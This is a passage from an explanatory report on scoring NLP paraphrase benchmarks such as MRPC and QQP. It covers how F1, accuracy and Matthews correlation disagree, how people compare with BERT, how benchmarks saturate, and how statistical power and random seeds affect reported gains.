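Published scores show the same disagreement. Hand, Christen and Ziyad (2024), in *Selecting a classification performance measure*, point out that a confusion matrix has only two free numbers once the size of each class is known. Accuracy and F1 together are therefore enough to reconstruct it, apart from rounding. The number of errors is (1 − accuracy) × 1,725, and rearranging the formula for F1 gives:

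TP = errors × F1 / (2 × (1 − F1))

The single-task BiLSTM made about 530 errors, which gives 1,021 true positives, 126 false negatives, 404 false positives and 174 true negatives. The system therefore correctly rejected only 30% of the non-equivalent pairs.

The table below applies this method to four of GLUE's baselines and to two older systems from ACL's list of MRPC results, Kozareva and Montoyo (2006) and Ji and Eisenstein (2013). ELMo and CoVe represent words using networks already trained on other text. Attention lets a system compare the words of one sentence with those of the other. The accuracy and F1 figures are published, except in the first row. The last three columns are calculated from them.

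| System | Accuracy | F1 | Equivalent pairs accepted | Non-equivalent pairs rejected | Matthews correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always-yes | 66.5 | 79.9 | 100% | 0% | 0 |
| BiLSTM with ELMo, MRPC only | 69.0 | 80.8 | 98% | 11% | 0.20 |
| BiLSTM, MRPC only | 69.3 | 79.4 | 89% | 30% | 0.24 |
| BiLSTM with CoVe, all tasks | 71.5 | 78.7 | 79% | 56% | 0.36 |
| BiLSTM with attention and ELMo, all tasks | 78.0 | 84.4 | 90% | 55% | 0.48 |
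| Ji and Eisenstein | 80.4 | 85.9 | 90% | 62% | 0.55 |
| Kozareva and Montoyo | 76.6 | 79.6 | 69% | 92% | 0.58 |

The single-task BiLSTM with ELMo labeled about 95% of the pairs as equivalent, yet it had a higher F1 than the BiLSTM with CoVe, which correctly rejected five times as many non-equivalent pairs. The CoVe system leads by only 0.2 points on GLUE's average of accuracy and F1, at 75.1 against 74.9.

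The plain BiLSTM correctly labelled 89% of the equivalent pairs, and the best of these baselines correctly labelled 90%. Nearly all of the improvement was on the non-equivalent pairs, where accuracy rose from 30% to 55%. F1 rose only from 79.4 to 84.4.

The two older systems differ even more. ACL sorts its list by F1, which puts Kozareva and Montoyo's system 21st of 23. By accuracy it would be eighth, and its Matthews correlation is higher than that of Ji and Eisenstein's system, which heads the list. This comparison assumes that both teams used the standard test set and calculated F1 for the "equivalent" class. If either did something else, the reconstructed figures for that system would be wrong.

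### Where F1 came from

Wang and colleagues write that because the classes are imbalanced, they "follow common practice" and report both accuracy and F1. That practice began in a field with a different kind of imbalance.

*A Review of the F-Measure* (Christen, Hand and Kirielle, 2023) traces the measure to Van Rijsbergen's 1979 textbook on information retrieval, the study of searching document collections. Van Rijsbergen defined a measure of effectiveness, E, and F is 1 − E. Organisers of a 1992 competition in extracting facts from text adopted the measure for language processing. They apparently called it F by accident, having mistaken a different function labelled F in the book for this one.

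In a search, only a few documents are relevant, and it doesn't matter how many irrelevant ones the system correctly leaves out. If 1% of a collection is relevant, a system that returns nothing has an accuracy of 99% and an F1 of 0. One that returns everything has an accuracy of 1% and an F1 of 0.02. Neither system separates relevant documents from irrelevant ones, and F1 is low for both, but accuracy is low only for the one that returns everything.

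QQP is closer to this situation than MRPC is. About 37% of its labelled pairs are duplicates, so a system that always predicts "no" has an accuracy of 63% but an F1 of 0. A system that always predicts "yes" has a non-negligible F1 of about 0.54, but its accuracy of 37% shows that it performs poorly.

The always-yes baseline is probably even lower on the QQP test set. Wang and colleagues' single-task system with attention and ELMo had an accuracy of 86.5% and an F1 of 66.1% there. By the method above, the duplicates it found make up about 13% of all test pairs, and its errors make up 13.5%. Even if every error was a missed duplicate, duplicates make up at most about 27% of the test set, so always answering yes would give an F1 of at most about 42%. All the GLUE baselines score higher, from 51.4% to 66.1%.

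In search, a system that always predicts the majority label, "not relevant", gets an F1 of 0. On MRPC the majority label is "equivalent", which is also the positive class, so a system that always predicts it gets an F1 of 0.80. If "not equivalent" were the positive class, F1 would work as it does in search. A system that always predicted "equivalent" would score 0, and one that always predicted "not equivalent" would score 0.50.

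The usual advice on F1 rarely specifies that the positive class should be the rare one. *Evaluating Supervised Machine Learning Models* (2026), for example, recommends F1 as especially useful in imbalanced settings without stating this condition. Opitz examined 42 papers that introduced competitions in text classification and found that 73.8% gave no argument for their choice of measure or only a stock phrase such as "as is standard". Another 14.3% gave a weak argument, such as that the labels were imbalanced. GLUE's explanation combines a stock phrase with a weak argument of this kind.

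### The dispute over F1

Powers (2015) argues in *What the F-measure doesn't measure* that F1 can rise when a system gets worse. In his example, developers of programs that label words as nouns or verbs found that they could raise F1 by always labeling "water" a noun instead of examining the context. Because "water" is a noun about 90% of the time, this gives a recall of 100% and a precision of 90%, so the F-measure is at least 90% however the two are weighted. In MRPC, the positive class, "equivalent", is likewise the more common one.

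He also objects to averaging F1 scores. Precision is a share of the "yes" answers, and recall is a share of the pairs that are positive. F1 is not a share of any set of items, so an average of several F1 scores has no clear meaning. Christen and colleagues agree, and compare F1 to a student's grade point average, which is a useful summary but doesn't measure any single quantity. GLUE's overall score, which mixes F1 with accuracy and correlations, can still rank systems, but a difference of one point has no fixed meaning.

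Chicco and Jurman make their case with invented and real data. In one invented example, a test for a disease correctly identifies 90 of 91 sick people but also classifies all 9 healthy people as sick. Its accuracy is 0.90 and its F1 is 0.95, but its Matthews correlation is −0.03, slightly worse than guessing.

Their real data describe gene activity in 62 people, 40 of whom (65%) had colon cancer, which is almost exactly MRPC's balance. They compared five classification methods. The one with the highest F1 (0.87) correctly identified 52% of the healthy people. The one with the highest Matthews correlation identified 69% of them, but its F1 of 0.81 ranked fourth. Each test set had only about 12 people, so even averaged over ten repetitions, the results are weak evidence about which method is better. They do show that the choice of measure can change which method ranks first at this level of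 imbalance.

They conclude that every scientific community should prefer Matthews correlation to F1 and accuracy. Their examples don't support so broad a claim, because they assume that mistakes on the two classes matter about equally, which depends on the use. Someone collecting paraphrases to train another program may care mainly about finding them, and Powers himself grants that F1 is "not unreasonable" if only one class is of interest. A company that merges duplicate questions may worry more about merging two that differ.

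*Does the evaluation stand up to evaluation?* (2023) takes this reasoning further and argues for judging a classifier by the harms and benefits of its decisions. System A makes 170 more false positives than system B and 170 fewer false negatives. B is therefore better if wrongly accepting a pair is worse than missing a paraphrase, A is better if the reverse is true, and they tie if both mistakes are equally bad. Choosing A because of its F1 assumes that missing a paraphrase is worse.

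Matthews correlation also has drawbacks. Opitz shows that it can sometimes rise when a system makes an additional error, that it changes with the balance of classes, and that it tends to favour systems whose answers are unevenly distributed. He concludes that no measure is perfect, and finds balanced accuracy easier to interpret.

GLUE's practice is also defensible because it reports accuracy next to F1. With both figures, a reader can reconstruct the whole confusion matrix, as in the table above, which is impossible with only F1 or only the average of the two. Many papers report less. *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation* (2025) surveyed papers at two machine-learning conferences. Of those with binary classifiers, 56% at one conference and 61% at the other reported accuracy, and no other measure appeared in as many as a quarter.

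The dispute also matters less when a system labels as many pairs equivalent as the human raters did. It then has as many false positives as false negatives, so precision, recall and F1 are equal, and Powers notes that the choice of measure makes no practical difference. Comparing the two totals is therefore a quick way to see whether an F1 score needs a closer look. The raters labelled 1,147 pairs equivalent, while A labelled 1,378 and B labelled 1,038.

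Both classes matter when testing whether a model recognises semantic equivalence. A model that accepts nearly every pair of news sentences on the same topic has not shown that it can distinguish pairs with the same meaning from pairs that only share a topic. The evidence for this ability comes mostly from the negative pairs, which Dolan and Brockett selected to be near misses, and F1 does not count the negative pairs a model correctly rejects.

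### How the threshold affects F1

Most classifiers produce a score, such as a 70% probability that two sentences are equivalent, and then compare it with a threshold. The threshold is usually 50%, but a developer can choose another. *Thresholding Classifiers to Maximize F1 Score* (Lipton, Elkan and Naryanaswamy, 2014) shows that if the probabilities are well calibrated, so that about 70% of the pairs with a score of 70% are equivalent, the best threshold for F1 is half of the highest F1 that the system can reach.

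The reason is easiest to see from another way of writing the formula:

F1 = 2TP / (number of "yes" answers + number of positive pairs)

Changing one answer from "no" to "yes" adds 1 to the bottom of the fraction. If the pair has probability s of being equivalent, the change also adds 2s to the top on average. The fraction grows only if 2s is greater than the current F1, so s must be greater than F1 / 2.

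Since F1 cannot exceed 1, this threshold is never above 50%. A system that can reach an F1 of 0.86 should label any pair with a probability above 43% as a paraphrase, including some pairs it rates as more likely to differ in meaning than to match. The threshold is only slightly below 50% for a strong system, but it falls as the system gets weaker.

A system that has learned nothing gives every pair the same probability. Lipton and colleagues proved that such a system gets its best expected F1 by labelling every pair positive, however rare positives are. They saw this effect in a program that assigned subject headings to medical articles from a set of 26,853. When the program lacked the information to predict a rare heading, maximising F1 led it to assign that heading often.

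MRPC's class balance adds to this tendency. A system that has learned only that two thirds of the pairs are equivalent will give each pair a probability of about 67%. This is above the ordinary threshold of 50%, so always answering yes is its best strategy for both accuracy and F1. Once a system has learned more than this, accuracy favours a threshold of 50% and F1 a lower one. Choosing training runs by F1 on the development set can have a similar effect, since it favours a run like A over one like B.

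The best threshold for judging a pair also depends on the other pairs in the test, even though they don't affect what its two sentences mean. Lipton and colleagues give the example of an item with a 10% probability of being positive. It should be labeled positive if every other item in the batch is less likely to be positive, but negative if the others all have a probability of 50%, because the threshold is then about 33%.

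### Measuring without a threshold

AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, does not require choosing a threshold. The curve plots the share of positive pairs the system accepts against the share of negative pairs it accepts, for every possible threshold. The area under it equals the chance that a random positive pair scores higher than a random negative one, with ties counting as half.

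Suppose three equivalent pairs score 0.9, 0.8 and 0.4, and two non-equivalent pairs score 0.6 and 0.3. There are six ways to match an equivalent pair with a non-equivalent one, and the equivalent pair has the higher score in five of them, so AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. A classifier that always answers yes gives every pair the same score, so its AUROC is 0.5 whatever the balance of classes.

AUROC needs scores that rank the pairs. If a system outputs only "yes" or "no", AUROC reduces to balanced accuracy. Hand and colleagues point out that AUROC averages over many thresholds, including some that nobody would use, so the system with the highest AUROC may not be the best at the threshold a user has to settle on. They consider such measures most useful when the system must be chosen before the threshold is known.

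Chicco and Jurman (2023), in *The Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) should replace the ROC AUC*, argue that Matthews correlation should also replace ROC AUC as the standard metric. *SoftMCC* (2026) more cautiously argues that the two metrics measure different things, and that the choice should depend on class balance and how the threshold will be set. ROC AUC measures how well a system ranks pairs, while Matthews correlation measures how good its final decisions are. A system can rank MRPC's pairs well and still misclassify many of them if its threshold is in the wrong place.

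### What to report

The four counts of the confusion matrix are the most useful MRPC results a paper can publish, because a reader can calculate every measure except AUROC from them. If a paper gives F1 instead, Christen and colleagues advise always adding precision and recall. They show two systems with the same F1 of 0.769, one with a precision of 0.942 and a recall of 0.650, and the other with a precision of 0.654 and a recall of 0.933.

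Opitz recommends stating the formula, which only 23.8% of the papers in his survey did, and combining accuracy with balanced accuracy. When there are few classes, he also suggests giving the recall for each one, which helps predict how a system would do on data with a different balance. For example, about 30% of the pairs in Dolan and Brockett's earlier hand-labelled set were positive. If systems A and B kept the same recall on each class in data with that balance, A's F1 would fall from 0.863 to 0.61 and B's from 0.842 to 0.70, reversing their order. This projection is rough, because real data would also contain easier or harder pairs.

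A paper should also say which label is positive, what threshold it used and whether the developers chose it on the development set. AUROC is worth adding if the system produces scores. An always-yes row in the results table takes no computing time and shows readers that a system can get an F1 of about 80 on MRPC by labelling every pair a paraphrase.

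## How people score on the same tasks

An accuracy of 85% on MRPC is hard to interpret unless we know how often people match the same labels. Nangia and Bowman (2019) measured this for all nine GLUE tasks in *Human vs. Muppet*. BERT matched the official labels more often than people did on both MRPC and QQP.

Nangia and Bowman hired crowdworkers through an online platform. For each task, workers read brief instructions and practised on 20 examples from the development set, with a button that revealed the correct answers. They needed to get at least 65% right to continue. The researchers set this threshold low because the platform could not stop workers from changing their answers after seeing the correct ones. For MRPC, it excluded hardly anyone who tried, because a worker who answered "yes" to all 20 pairs would get about 67% right on average.

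Five workers, paid about $17 an hour for the main labelling work, labelled each of 500 randomly chosen test items per task (145 for the tiny WNLI). The majority vote became the human answer, except on STS-B, where the researchers averaged the five scores. They also tested BERT on the items where all five workers agreed, and trained it on smaller sets of examples.

| | MRPC (accuracy / F1) | QQP (accuracy / F1) | SST-2 (accuracy) | STS-B (Pearson / Spearman) | GLUE average |
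|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 80.8 / 86.3 | 80.4 / 59.5 | 97.8 | 92.7 / 92.6 | 87.1 |
| BERT | 85.4 / 89.3 | 89.3 / 72.1 | 94.9 | 87.6 / 86.5 | 80.5 |
| People, unanimous items only | 90.2 / 93.6 | 89.4 / 74.1 | 100.0 | 98.9 / 94.7 | 93.7 |
| BERT, same items | 88.9 / 92.7 | 92.5 / 78.0 | 97.5 | 95.8 / 82.3 | 83.5 |
| BERT, at most 5,000 training examples | 85.4 / 89.3 | 82.2 / 61.0 | 92.0 | 87.1 / 85.8 | 75.8 |
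| BERT, 1,000 training examples | 78.5 / 84.3 | 77.8 / 55.8 | 90.4 | 83.6 / 82.3 | 70.7 |
| BERT, 500 training examples | 74.0 / 80.7 | 75.4 / 51.2 | 88.1 | 77.3 / 75.2 | 68.5 |

People scored higher than BERT on six of the nine tasks, and BERT scored higher on MRPC, QQP and QNLI. People also had the higher average, but a later system beat the human average by 1.3 points, according to *SuperGLUE* (2019), the paper that introduced GLUE's harder successor.

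If the 500 MRPC pairs had the same balance of labels as the whole test set, the accuracy and F1 scores imply that the workers accepted about 91% of the equivalent pairs, almost the same as BERT's 92%. But they rejected only about 61% of the non-equivalent pairs, compared with BERT's 73%. Nearly all of BERT's lead therefore comes from near-equivalent pairs that the original raters had rejected and the workers accepted. The workers were more lenient even though they could see conflicting dates and figures that the tags had hidden from the original raters. They scored almost the same as Ji and Eisenstein's 2013 system.

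### When all five workers agreed

Nangia and Bowman suspected that unclear label definitions were lowering people's scores. Keeping only the unanimous items removes many where the instructions don't settle the answer, but it also removes items that are difficult even for someone who knows what the task requires. BERT had learned from thousands of labelled examples, so in theory only the difficult items should lower its score. If people's scores rise more than BERT's on the unanimous items, the extra gain suggests that the instructions were unclear.

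On MRPC, people's accuracy rose by 9.4 points and BERT's by 3.5, which put people slightly ahead. On QQP, people gained 9.0 points and BERT gained 3.2, which left BERT with a smaller lead. Nangia and Bowman took these results as support for their suspicion.

The comparison favours people, however, because it includes only items on which the human annotators all agreed. A unanimous vote is usually more reliable than a vote of three to two, whatever the reason for the disagreement. If the researchers had instead kept the items on which five separately trained copies of BERT agreed, BERT would probably have gained more. The human lead on MRPC is also only 1.3 points, which is six or seven pairs if all 500 were unanimous and fewer if they were not.

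The remaining errors are better evidence of a problem with the labels. On SST-2, the official label never contradicted a unanimous vote. It contradicted 9.8% of unanimous votes on MRPC and 10.6% on QQP. Five people can all make the same mistake, but some of these labels are probably wrong or follow a rule that the workers did not know. The PG&E pair, with its hidden share prices, shows how this could happen.

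For QQP, the researchers had no access to Quora's labelling instructions and found it hard to infer simple ones from the data. Among 25 random pairs they print, Quora labelled "How do you prepare for a job interview?" a duplicate of a question about preparing for a first job interview. But it labelled a question about European countries where university education is mostly free for Indians as different from one about countries with free education for Indian students. In both pairs, one question is narrower than the other, and twenty examples are unlikely to teach anyone which kinds of narrowing make two questions different.

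### BERT with fewer examples

BERT lost its advantage over people on the paraphrase tasks when it had less training data, and with 1,000 examples it scored below them on both. With 500, its F1 on MRPC was less than a point higher than the F1 from always answering "yes". On QQP, 5,000 examples gave BERT a small lead over people, and the full 364,000 raised its accuracy by another seven points.

This fits the idea that BERT had been learning Quora's and Microsoft's labelling habits, but it isn't specific evidence for it. BERT also needs examples to learn what a task is, whereas people can learn that from the instructions. With 500 examples, its accuracy on MNLI, the large entailment task, fell from 86.7% to 61.8%, a steeper drop than on either paraphrase task. People matched 92% of the MNLI labels after the same brief training, so unclear definitions can hardly explain that drop. The experiment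 does establish that BERT's lead over people on MRPC and QQP depended on having far more than 20 examples.

### Matching labels without judging meaning better

A model can outscore people on a test like MRPC even if it is worse at judging meaning. Suppose a test has 1,000 pairs. For 800 of them, any careful reader would choose the official label. For the other 200, the label depends on how much extra detail the original raters happened to tolerate. A person who gets 780 of the clear pairs right, and half of the other 200 by guessing, scores 88%. A model that gets only 750 of the clear pairs right, but has learned the raters' habits well enough to get 150 of the others, scores 90%.

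These numbers are invented, but MRPC gives a model plenty of chances to learn this way. A worker who practised on 20 pairs saw six or seven that the original raters had rejected. BERT's training set contained about 1,200 such pairs, which is enough to learn patterns in what the raters tolerated, including any that have little to do with meaning.

The STS-B results also suggest that labeling conventions affect performance. BERT had more training examples for this similar task than for MRPC, yet people outscored it by 5.1 points on Pearson correlation and 6.1 on Spearman. One likely reason is that STS-B defines each grade in writing, which leaves people less to infer from examples. Another is that the official scores are averages of crowd workers' ratings, so a second crowd's average should be similar.

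### Briefly trained crowdworkers are a low bar

The human scores might also be low because the workers had little training. Nangia and Bowman call their estimate conservative, and results on GLUE's grammar task support this. Their crowdworkers had a Matthews correlation of 0.664 on that task, while five linguistics PhD students in an earlier study reached 0.713.

Better-trained people would probably score higher on MRPC too. The original raters agreed on 84% of pairs, so each would have matched the final labels on about 92%. That figure is inflated because their own votes helped decide the labels, but it is well above BERT's 85.4%. BERT did better than people who were new to the task, which is a much weaker result than doing better than people who know it well.

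More practice would also teach people the conventions, so a higher human score would not necessarily mean that they understood the sentences better. Distinguishing better understanding from learned conventions would require training people on hundreds of pairs, then checking whether they improved on the clear cases or the doubtful ones.

In *What's the Meaning of Superhuman Performance in Today's NLU?* (NLU is natural language understanding), Declerck, Tedeschi and colleagues (2023) argue more broadly against claims that language systems have surpassed people. By then, the human baseline ranked 23rd on the GLUE leaderboard. They point out that IBM's chess computer Deep Blue had to beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, while language systems often only have to beat a vaguely defined human average.

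Most of their evidence comes from SuperGLUE and SQuAD, a reading-comprehension benchmark. They found that:

- people had often labelled only a small part of the test set, in one case 3%, while systems had labelled all of it;
- pay for one task was $3.60 an hour, and for another, where people got 18.2% of the answers wrong, it was unknown;
- some official answers were wrong. One passage explains that shower gel is a fine substitute for shampoo, but the official answer to whether it is bad to wash your hair with it is "true".

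They add that a system can learn accidental patterns shared by the training and test items, and so give the official answer without good evidence for it, which people new to the test cannot do.

Only some of these criticisms apply to GLUE's paraphrase tasks. The workers again labelled only part of each test set, but they labelled a random sample, which makes the human score less precise but does not favour people or models. The pay was better, and Nangia and Bowman used the same procedure for every task. The objections about brief training and doubtful labels still apply in full.

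Declerck and colleagues conclude that there is no real evidence that the language models of the time were superhuman. They also acknowledge that they have not shown that people are still better, because that would require new experiments under fair conditions.

### Four raters, 500 question pairs

Declerck and colleagues recommend that benchmarks publish each annotator's answers and ask annotators to explain them. MRPC includes neither individual answers nor explanations, but a newer dataset built from QQP has both. *LeWiDi-2025 at NLPerspectives* (Leonardelli, Casola and colleagues, 2025) describes a competition called Learning with Disagreements (LeWiDi), in which systems had to predict how people's judgements vary. For its paraphrase task, four people each rated the same 500 question pairs from -5 (definitely not paraphrases) to 5 (definitely paraphrases) and briefly explained each score.

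Raters often disagreed. Four raters scored the pair "Have you seen an alien craft?" and "Have you ever seen an alien?" as -1, -3, 5 and 4. A majority vote would end in a tie, and adding a fifth rater would produce a label that looked confident but didn't show how divided the raters were.

Chen, Hong and colleagues analysed the same ratings in *Human Label Variation as Stable Signal* (2026). Across the 300 training pairs, two raters gave the same score 28% of the time. They were within one point of each other 52% of the time, and at least four points apart 33% of the time. The average gap between two raters ranged from 1.52 to 4.17 points, depending on which two were compared. One rater gave low scores to 59.2% of the pairs, while another gave high scores to 79.2%.

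The raters' explanations suggest that they had different ideas of what a paraphrase is. One mostly considered whether the questions were on the same topic. Another mostly considered whether they would lead to the same answer, which is the closest of the four approaches to semantic equivalence. A third compared exactly what each question asked for. The fourth weighed shared phrases against differences in detail, and in one case gave "no penalty" for a difference because the questions followed a standard template.

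Some of the disagreement is only about how to use the scale. *Opt-ICL at LeWiDi-2025* (Sorensen and Choi, 2025) includes a pair of questions about what new employees should know before their first day, one about Exact Sciences and the other about Garmin. A rater gave this pair -1 because the companies are different. Another rater might give it -5 for the same reason, and both would be judging that the questions are not paraphrases. The raters of the alien pair disagreed about the judgment itself, since two scored it above zero and two below.

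### How well systems predicted the disagreement

One task in the competition was to predict the spread of the four ratings. Predictions were scored by Wasserstein distance, which here is the average number of points the predicted ratings would have to move to match the real ones. The best system scored 0.98, compared with 3.23 for always predicting the most frequent spread. The other task was to predict each person's rating. The best system's average error was 0.080 of the scale's range, or about 0.8 points, compared with 3.6 points for always predicting the most frequent rating.

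The system that best predicted individual raters' answers was a version of BERT given each question pair and information about the rater. Sorensen and Choi, who won the competition overall, used a larger language model and included examples of a rater's earlier answers in its input. Increasing the number of examples from one to about 35 reduced the average error from 2.2 points to 1.2. Leaving out the rater's age, gender, nationality and education made almost no difference, so the useful information was in the earlier answers.

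Ignatev, Li and colleagues (2025), in *DeMeVa at LeWiDi-2025*, found that models copied specific habits of a rater after seeing ten of that rater's answers. One rater often gave unrelated questions a 0 instead of a negative score, and the models did the same when predicting that rater's scores. For two other raters who rarely used 0, the models never predicted it. But the models also tended to predict that everyone would agree on pairs that looked straightforward, even though the raters had differed.

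Chen and colleagues fine-tuned small models on 300 paraphrase ratings by one person. On new pairs, the models' predictions were off by about 1.5 points on average, compared with 2.5 and 3.2 points without this training. An error of 1.5 points is roughly the gap between the two most similar raters, and much smaller than the gaps between the others. The models improved by learning how that person rates, and a model could outscore newcomers on MRPC or QQP in the same way.

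The competition's paraphrase test had only 50 pairs, and all four raters also appeared in the training data. The results therefore don't show how well any of these systems would predict a new rater's judgements.

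## Leaderboard gains, test-set size and random variation

The best published accuracy on MRPC rose from 75% in 2005 to 92.6% in January 2022. Some of that rise came in jumps of five points or more, and some in steps of about half a point, or roughly nine sentence pairs. Steps that small may be due to chance, because a score depends partly on which pairs were sampled for the test set, and random choices in fine-tuning change the score from one run to the next.

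### MRPC scores from 2005 to 2022

A 2006 baseline has the lowest score on ACL's list of MRPC results. It compared the words in the two sentences, giving rare words more weight. Its accuracy was 65.4% and its F1 was 75.3, both worse than always answering "yes". A supervised system from 2005 had already reached 75.0% accuracy using measures developed to evaluate machine translations. Ji and Eisenstein reached 80.4% in 2013, and none of the later systems on the list, which runs to 2016, did better.

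BERT then scored 85.4% on MRPC. *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility* (Card, Henderson and colleagues, 2020) gives 92.0% as the best MRPC score on the GLUE leaderboard on 6 May 2020. *Bag of Tricks for Effective Language Model Pretraining and Downstream Adaptation* (Zhong, Ding and colleagues, 2023) reproduces the leaderboard's top entries from 1 January 2022, when two systems tied for first on MRPC with 92.6%.

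| Year | System | Accuracy | F1 | Test pairs wrong (of 1,725) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2005 | Translation measures as features | 75.0 | 82.7 | 431 |
| 2006 | Word-vector baseline | 65.4 | 75.3 | 597 |
| 2013 | Ji and Eisenstein | 80.4 | 85.9 | 338 |
| 2018 | BERT | 85.4 | 89.3 | 252 |
| 2020 | Best on the leaderboard in May | 92.0 | 94.0 | 138 |
| 2022 | Best on the leaderboard in January | 92.6 | 94.5 | 128 |

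Accuracy took eight years to rise from 75.0% to 80.4%. BERT and its successors then removed well over half of the remaining errors in about two years. Progress almost stopped after May 2020, and the best result improved by ten correctly classified pairs over the next 20 months.

### How GLUE ran out of room

GLUE's overall average rose even faster. *SuperGLUE* reports scores of 66.5 for a system built on ELMo, 72.8 for OpenAI's GPT and 80.2 for BERT. By early July 2019, just over a year after GLUE's release, the top score was 88.4, above the human estimate of 87.1. The leading system beat the human score on four of the nine tasks.

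GLUE's creators concluded that it was no longer suitable for measuring progress, although they did not think that machines had mastered English. On GLUE's diagnostic set of entailment problems, the best systems scored 0.42 on a correlation measure, compared with 0.80 for people, and did no better than chance on some kinds of sentence. For the replacement, SuperGLUE, the team collected about 30 proposed tasks and discarded those that were too easy for a BERT-based system or too hard for people without long training. From GLUE, they kept only the two hardest tasks, RTE and a reworked version of the pronoun task WNLI. SuperGLUE has no paraphrase or sentiment task.

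SuperGLUE, the replacement for GLUE, was also soon surpassed. Microsoft announced that its DeBERTa model had scored above the human baseline, with a leaderboard dated 6 January 2021.

Developers kept submitting to the old leaderboard. Microsoft reported that its T-NLRv5 model had matched the human estimate on MNLI and RTE, the last two GLUE tasks where no system had done so. Zhong and colleagues then took first place with an average of 91.3, and described their model, Vega v1, as the first to exceed human performance on SST-2 and WNLI. Vega scored 97.9% on SST-2, compared with 97.8% for humans. The human figure came from 500 reviews, so its margin of error is about 1.3 points. On WNLI, Vega's lead is three items out of 146. First place appears to have last changed in October 2022, when Microsoft announced that its multilingual model T-ULRv6 had taken it.

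### How far a score can be off by chance

MRPC's 1,725 test pairs are a sample of the pairs that the same articles, filters and raters could have produced. Another sample would contain a few more or a few fewer of the pairs that a given system gets wrong. The typical size of this fluctuation is the standard error. For a system with accuracy p on n items, it is:

standard error = √(p × (1 − p) / n)

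A system with 92% accuracy on 1,725 pairs has a standard error of √(0.92 × 0.08 / 1,725) = 0.0065, or 0.65 percentage points. About 95% of samples of this size would give a score within 1.96 standard errors, or about 1.3 points, of the system's long-run accuracy.

| Items | Accuracy | 95% margin, in points |
|---|---|---|
| MRPC test set: 1,725 | 92.0% | ±1.3 |
| MRPC development set: 408 | 90.0% | ±2.9 |
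| SST-2 test set: 1,821 | 97.2% | ±0.8 |
| QQP test set: 390,965 | 91.0% | ±0.09 |

A score of 92.0% on MRPC is therefore compatible with a long-run accuracy anywhere from 90.7% to 93.3%. Eight of the nine systems in Zhong and colleagues' table fall in that range. Their ranking on MRPC also has little to do with their overall ranking on GLUE. The system ranked second overall was seventh on MRPC, and one of the two tied for first on MRPC was seventh overall.

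The margin of error is more than twice as wide on the development set. In papers that report development scores, such as *EmbBERT*, two methods' scores would need to differ by several points before sampling error became an unlikely explanation.

These margins overstate the uncertainty about a difference, however, because both systems answer the same pairs. If a sample happens to contain many hard pairs, both scores fall together. The standard test for this situation, McNemar's test, ignores every pair that both systems get right or both get wrong. It uses only b, the number that only the first system gets right, and c, the number that only the second gets right:

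χ² = (b − c)² / (b + c)

If the two systems are equally good, b and c should be about the same, and a value above 3.84 would arise by chance less than 5% of the time. Researchers conventionally call such a result significant.

The rise from 92.0% to 92.6% is a net gain of ten pairs. If one system alone was right on 40 pairs and the other alone on 30, χ² is 100 / 70, or 1.4, which is well short of significance. The same gain would be significant at the 5% level only if the systems differed on 26 pairs or fewer, and at 26, split 18 to 8, it would barely qualify. Readers cannot run this test because the leaderboard publishes the two scores but not the number of pairs that each system alone got right.

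### Statistical power

A test can also miss a real improvement. Statistical power is the probability that an experiment will detect a true difference of a given size, and researchers often treat 80% as the minimum. Power rises with the number of test items and the size of the difference. It also rises when the two systems make mostly the same mistakes, because b and c are then less noisy.

Card and colleagues estimated the smallest gain over the best system of May 2020 that an experiment would detect with 80% power. The estimate depends on how often two strong systems are right or wrong on the same items, so they obtained ten high-scoring models' predictions on the test set from GLUE's organisers and fitted a formula to them. They compared the smallest detectable gains with the gains reported in papers that had claimed a new best result.

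| Task | Test items | Smallest reliably detectable gain | Average claimed gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| MRPC | 1,725 | 1.62 points | 0.63 points |
| SST-2 | 1,821 | 1.02 points | 0.57 points |
| RTE | 3,000 | 1.23 points | 3.89 points |
| QQP | 390,965 | 0.11 points | 0.36 points |

On MRPC, the smallest detectable gain is about 28 pairs, but the average claimed gain was about 11. RTE's test set is not much bigger, but its size mattered less because systems were still improving by several points at a time. QQP has so many test pairs that even a gain of 0.2 points is detectable.

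The number of test items needed grows with the square of the precision required. To detect a gain of 0.63 points instead of 1.62, MRPC's test set would have to be about 6.6 times as large, with about 11,400 pairs, but the whole corpus has only 5,801, including the training data.

Low power also makes statistically significant results exaggerate the true gain. A threshold of 28 pairs implies that two strong systems differ on roughly 100 pairs, in which case b and c must be at least 20 apart to pass McNemar's test, a gain of 1.16 points. If the true gain is 0.63 points, an experiment will pass only about one time in five, and the measured gain will then be at least 1.16 points, nearly twice the true one. Journals and conferences that favour significant results will tend to publish these overestimates.

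Card and colleagues applied the same reasoning to 119 accuracy comparisons from 14 earlier papers, including 57 claims of improvement. Most of the papers reported no significance test on the test set. By the team's estimate, only 46% of the claimed improvements came from comparisons with adequate power, and about 51% would have been significant. Both figures are predictions from a fitted formula, because the team did not have most of the systems' answers. They advised the field to enlarge MRPC and SST-2 or stop using them to compare models.

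### A measure of saturation

Six years later, Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026) quantified the problem in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*. They call a benchmark saturated when nobody can reliably tell its top systems apart and those systems score near the highest level observed. Their index divides the gap between the first and fifth systems' scores by the standard error of that gap to get R, then calculates exp(−R²). A value near 1 means that the gap is very small compared with its standard error. Of 60 language-model benchmarks, 29 scored 0.7 or more, which the researchers class as high or very high saturation.

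MRPC's top five scores in January 2022 ranged from 91.9% to 92.6%. Akhtar and colleagues' saturation index for these scores is 0.99, about as saturated as a benchmark can be, but that figure depends on a debatable choice. To stop very large test sets from dominating the results, they replace the number of items with its square root, which treats MRPC as if it had 42 test pairs. With all 1,725 pairs, the index is 0.55, in their "moderate" band. With either test-set size, the gap between first and fifth is small enough to be random variation.

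They also found that benchmarks with larger test sets were less saturated, partly because the formula for the index includes test-set size. GLUE hides its test labels to protect its scores, but benchmarks with private test sets were no less saturated than public ones in this sample, though only four of the 60 were private.

### The same model with a different random seed

Training adds a source of variation beyond sampling error in the test items. When developers fine-tune BERT for a yes-or-no task, they add a small final layer that turns its output into a label. This layer starts from random numbers, and the training examples arrive in random order. The computer generates both from a number called the random seed, so changing the seed changes the trained model even if everything else stays the same.

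Dodge, Ilharco and colleagues (2020), in *Fine-Tuning Pretrained Language Models*, measured how starting values and the order of the training data affect results with the larger version of BERT. For MRPC they combined 25 sets of starting values with 25 orderings, for 625 runs. For SST-2 they used 15 of each, for 225 runs. The sets of starting values differed in only 2,048 of the model's 340 million parameters.

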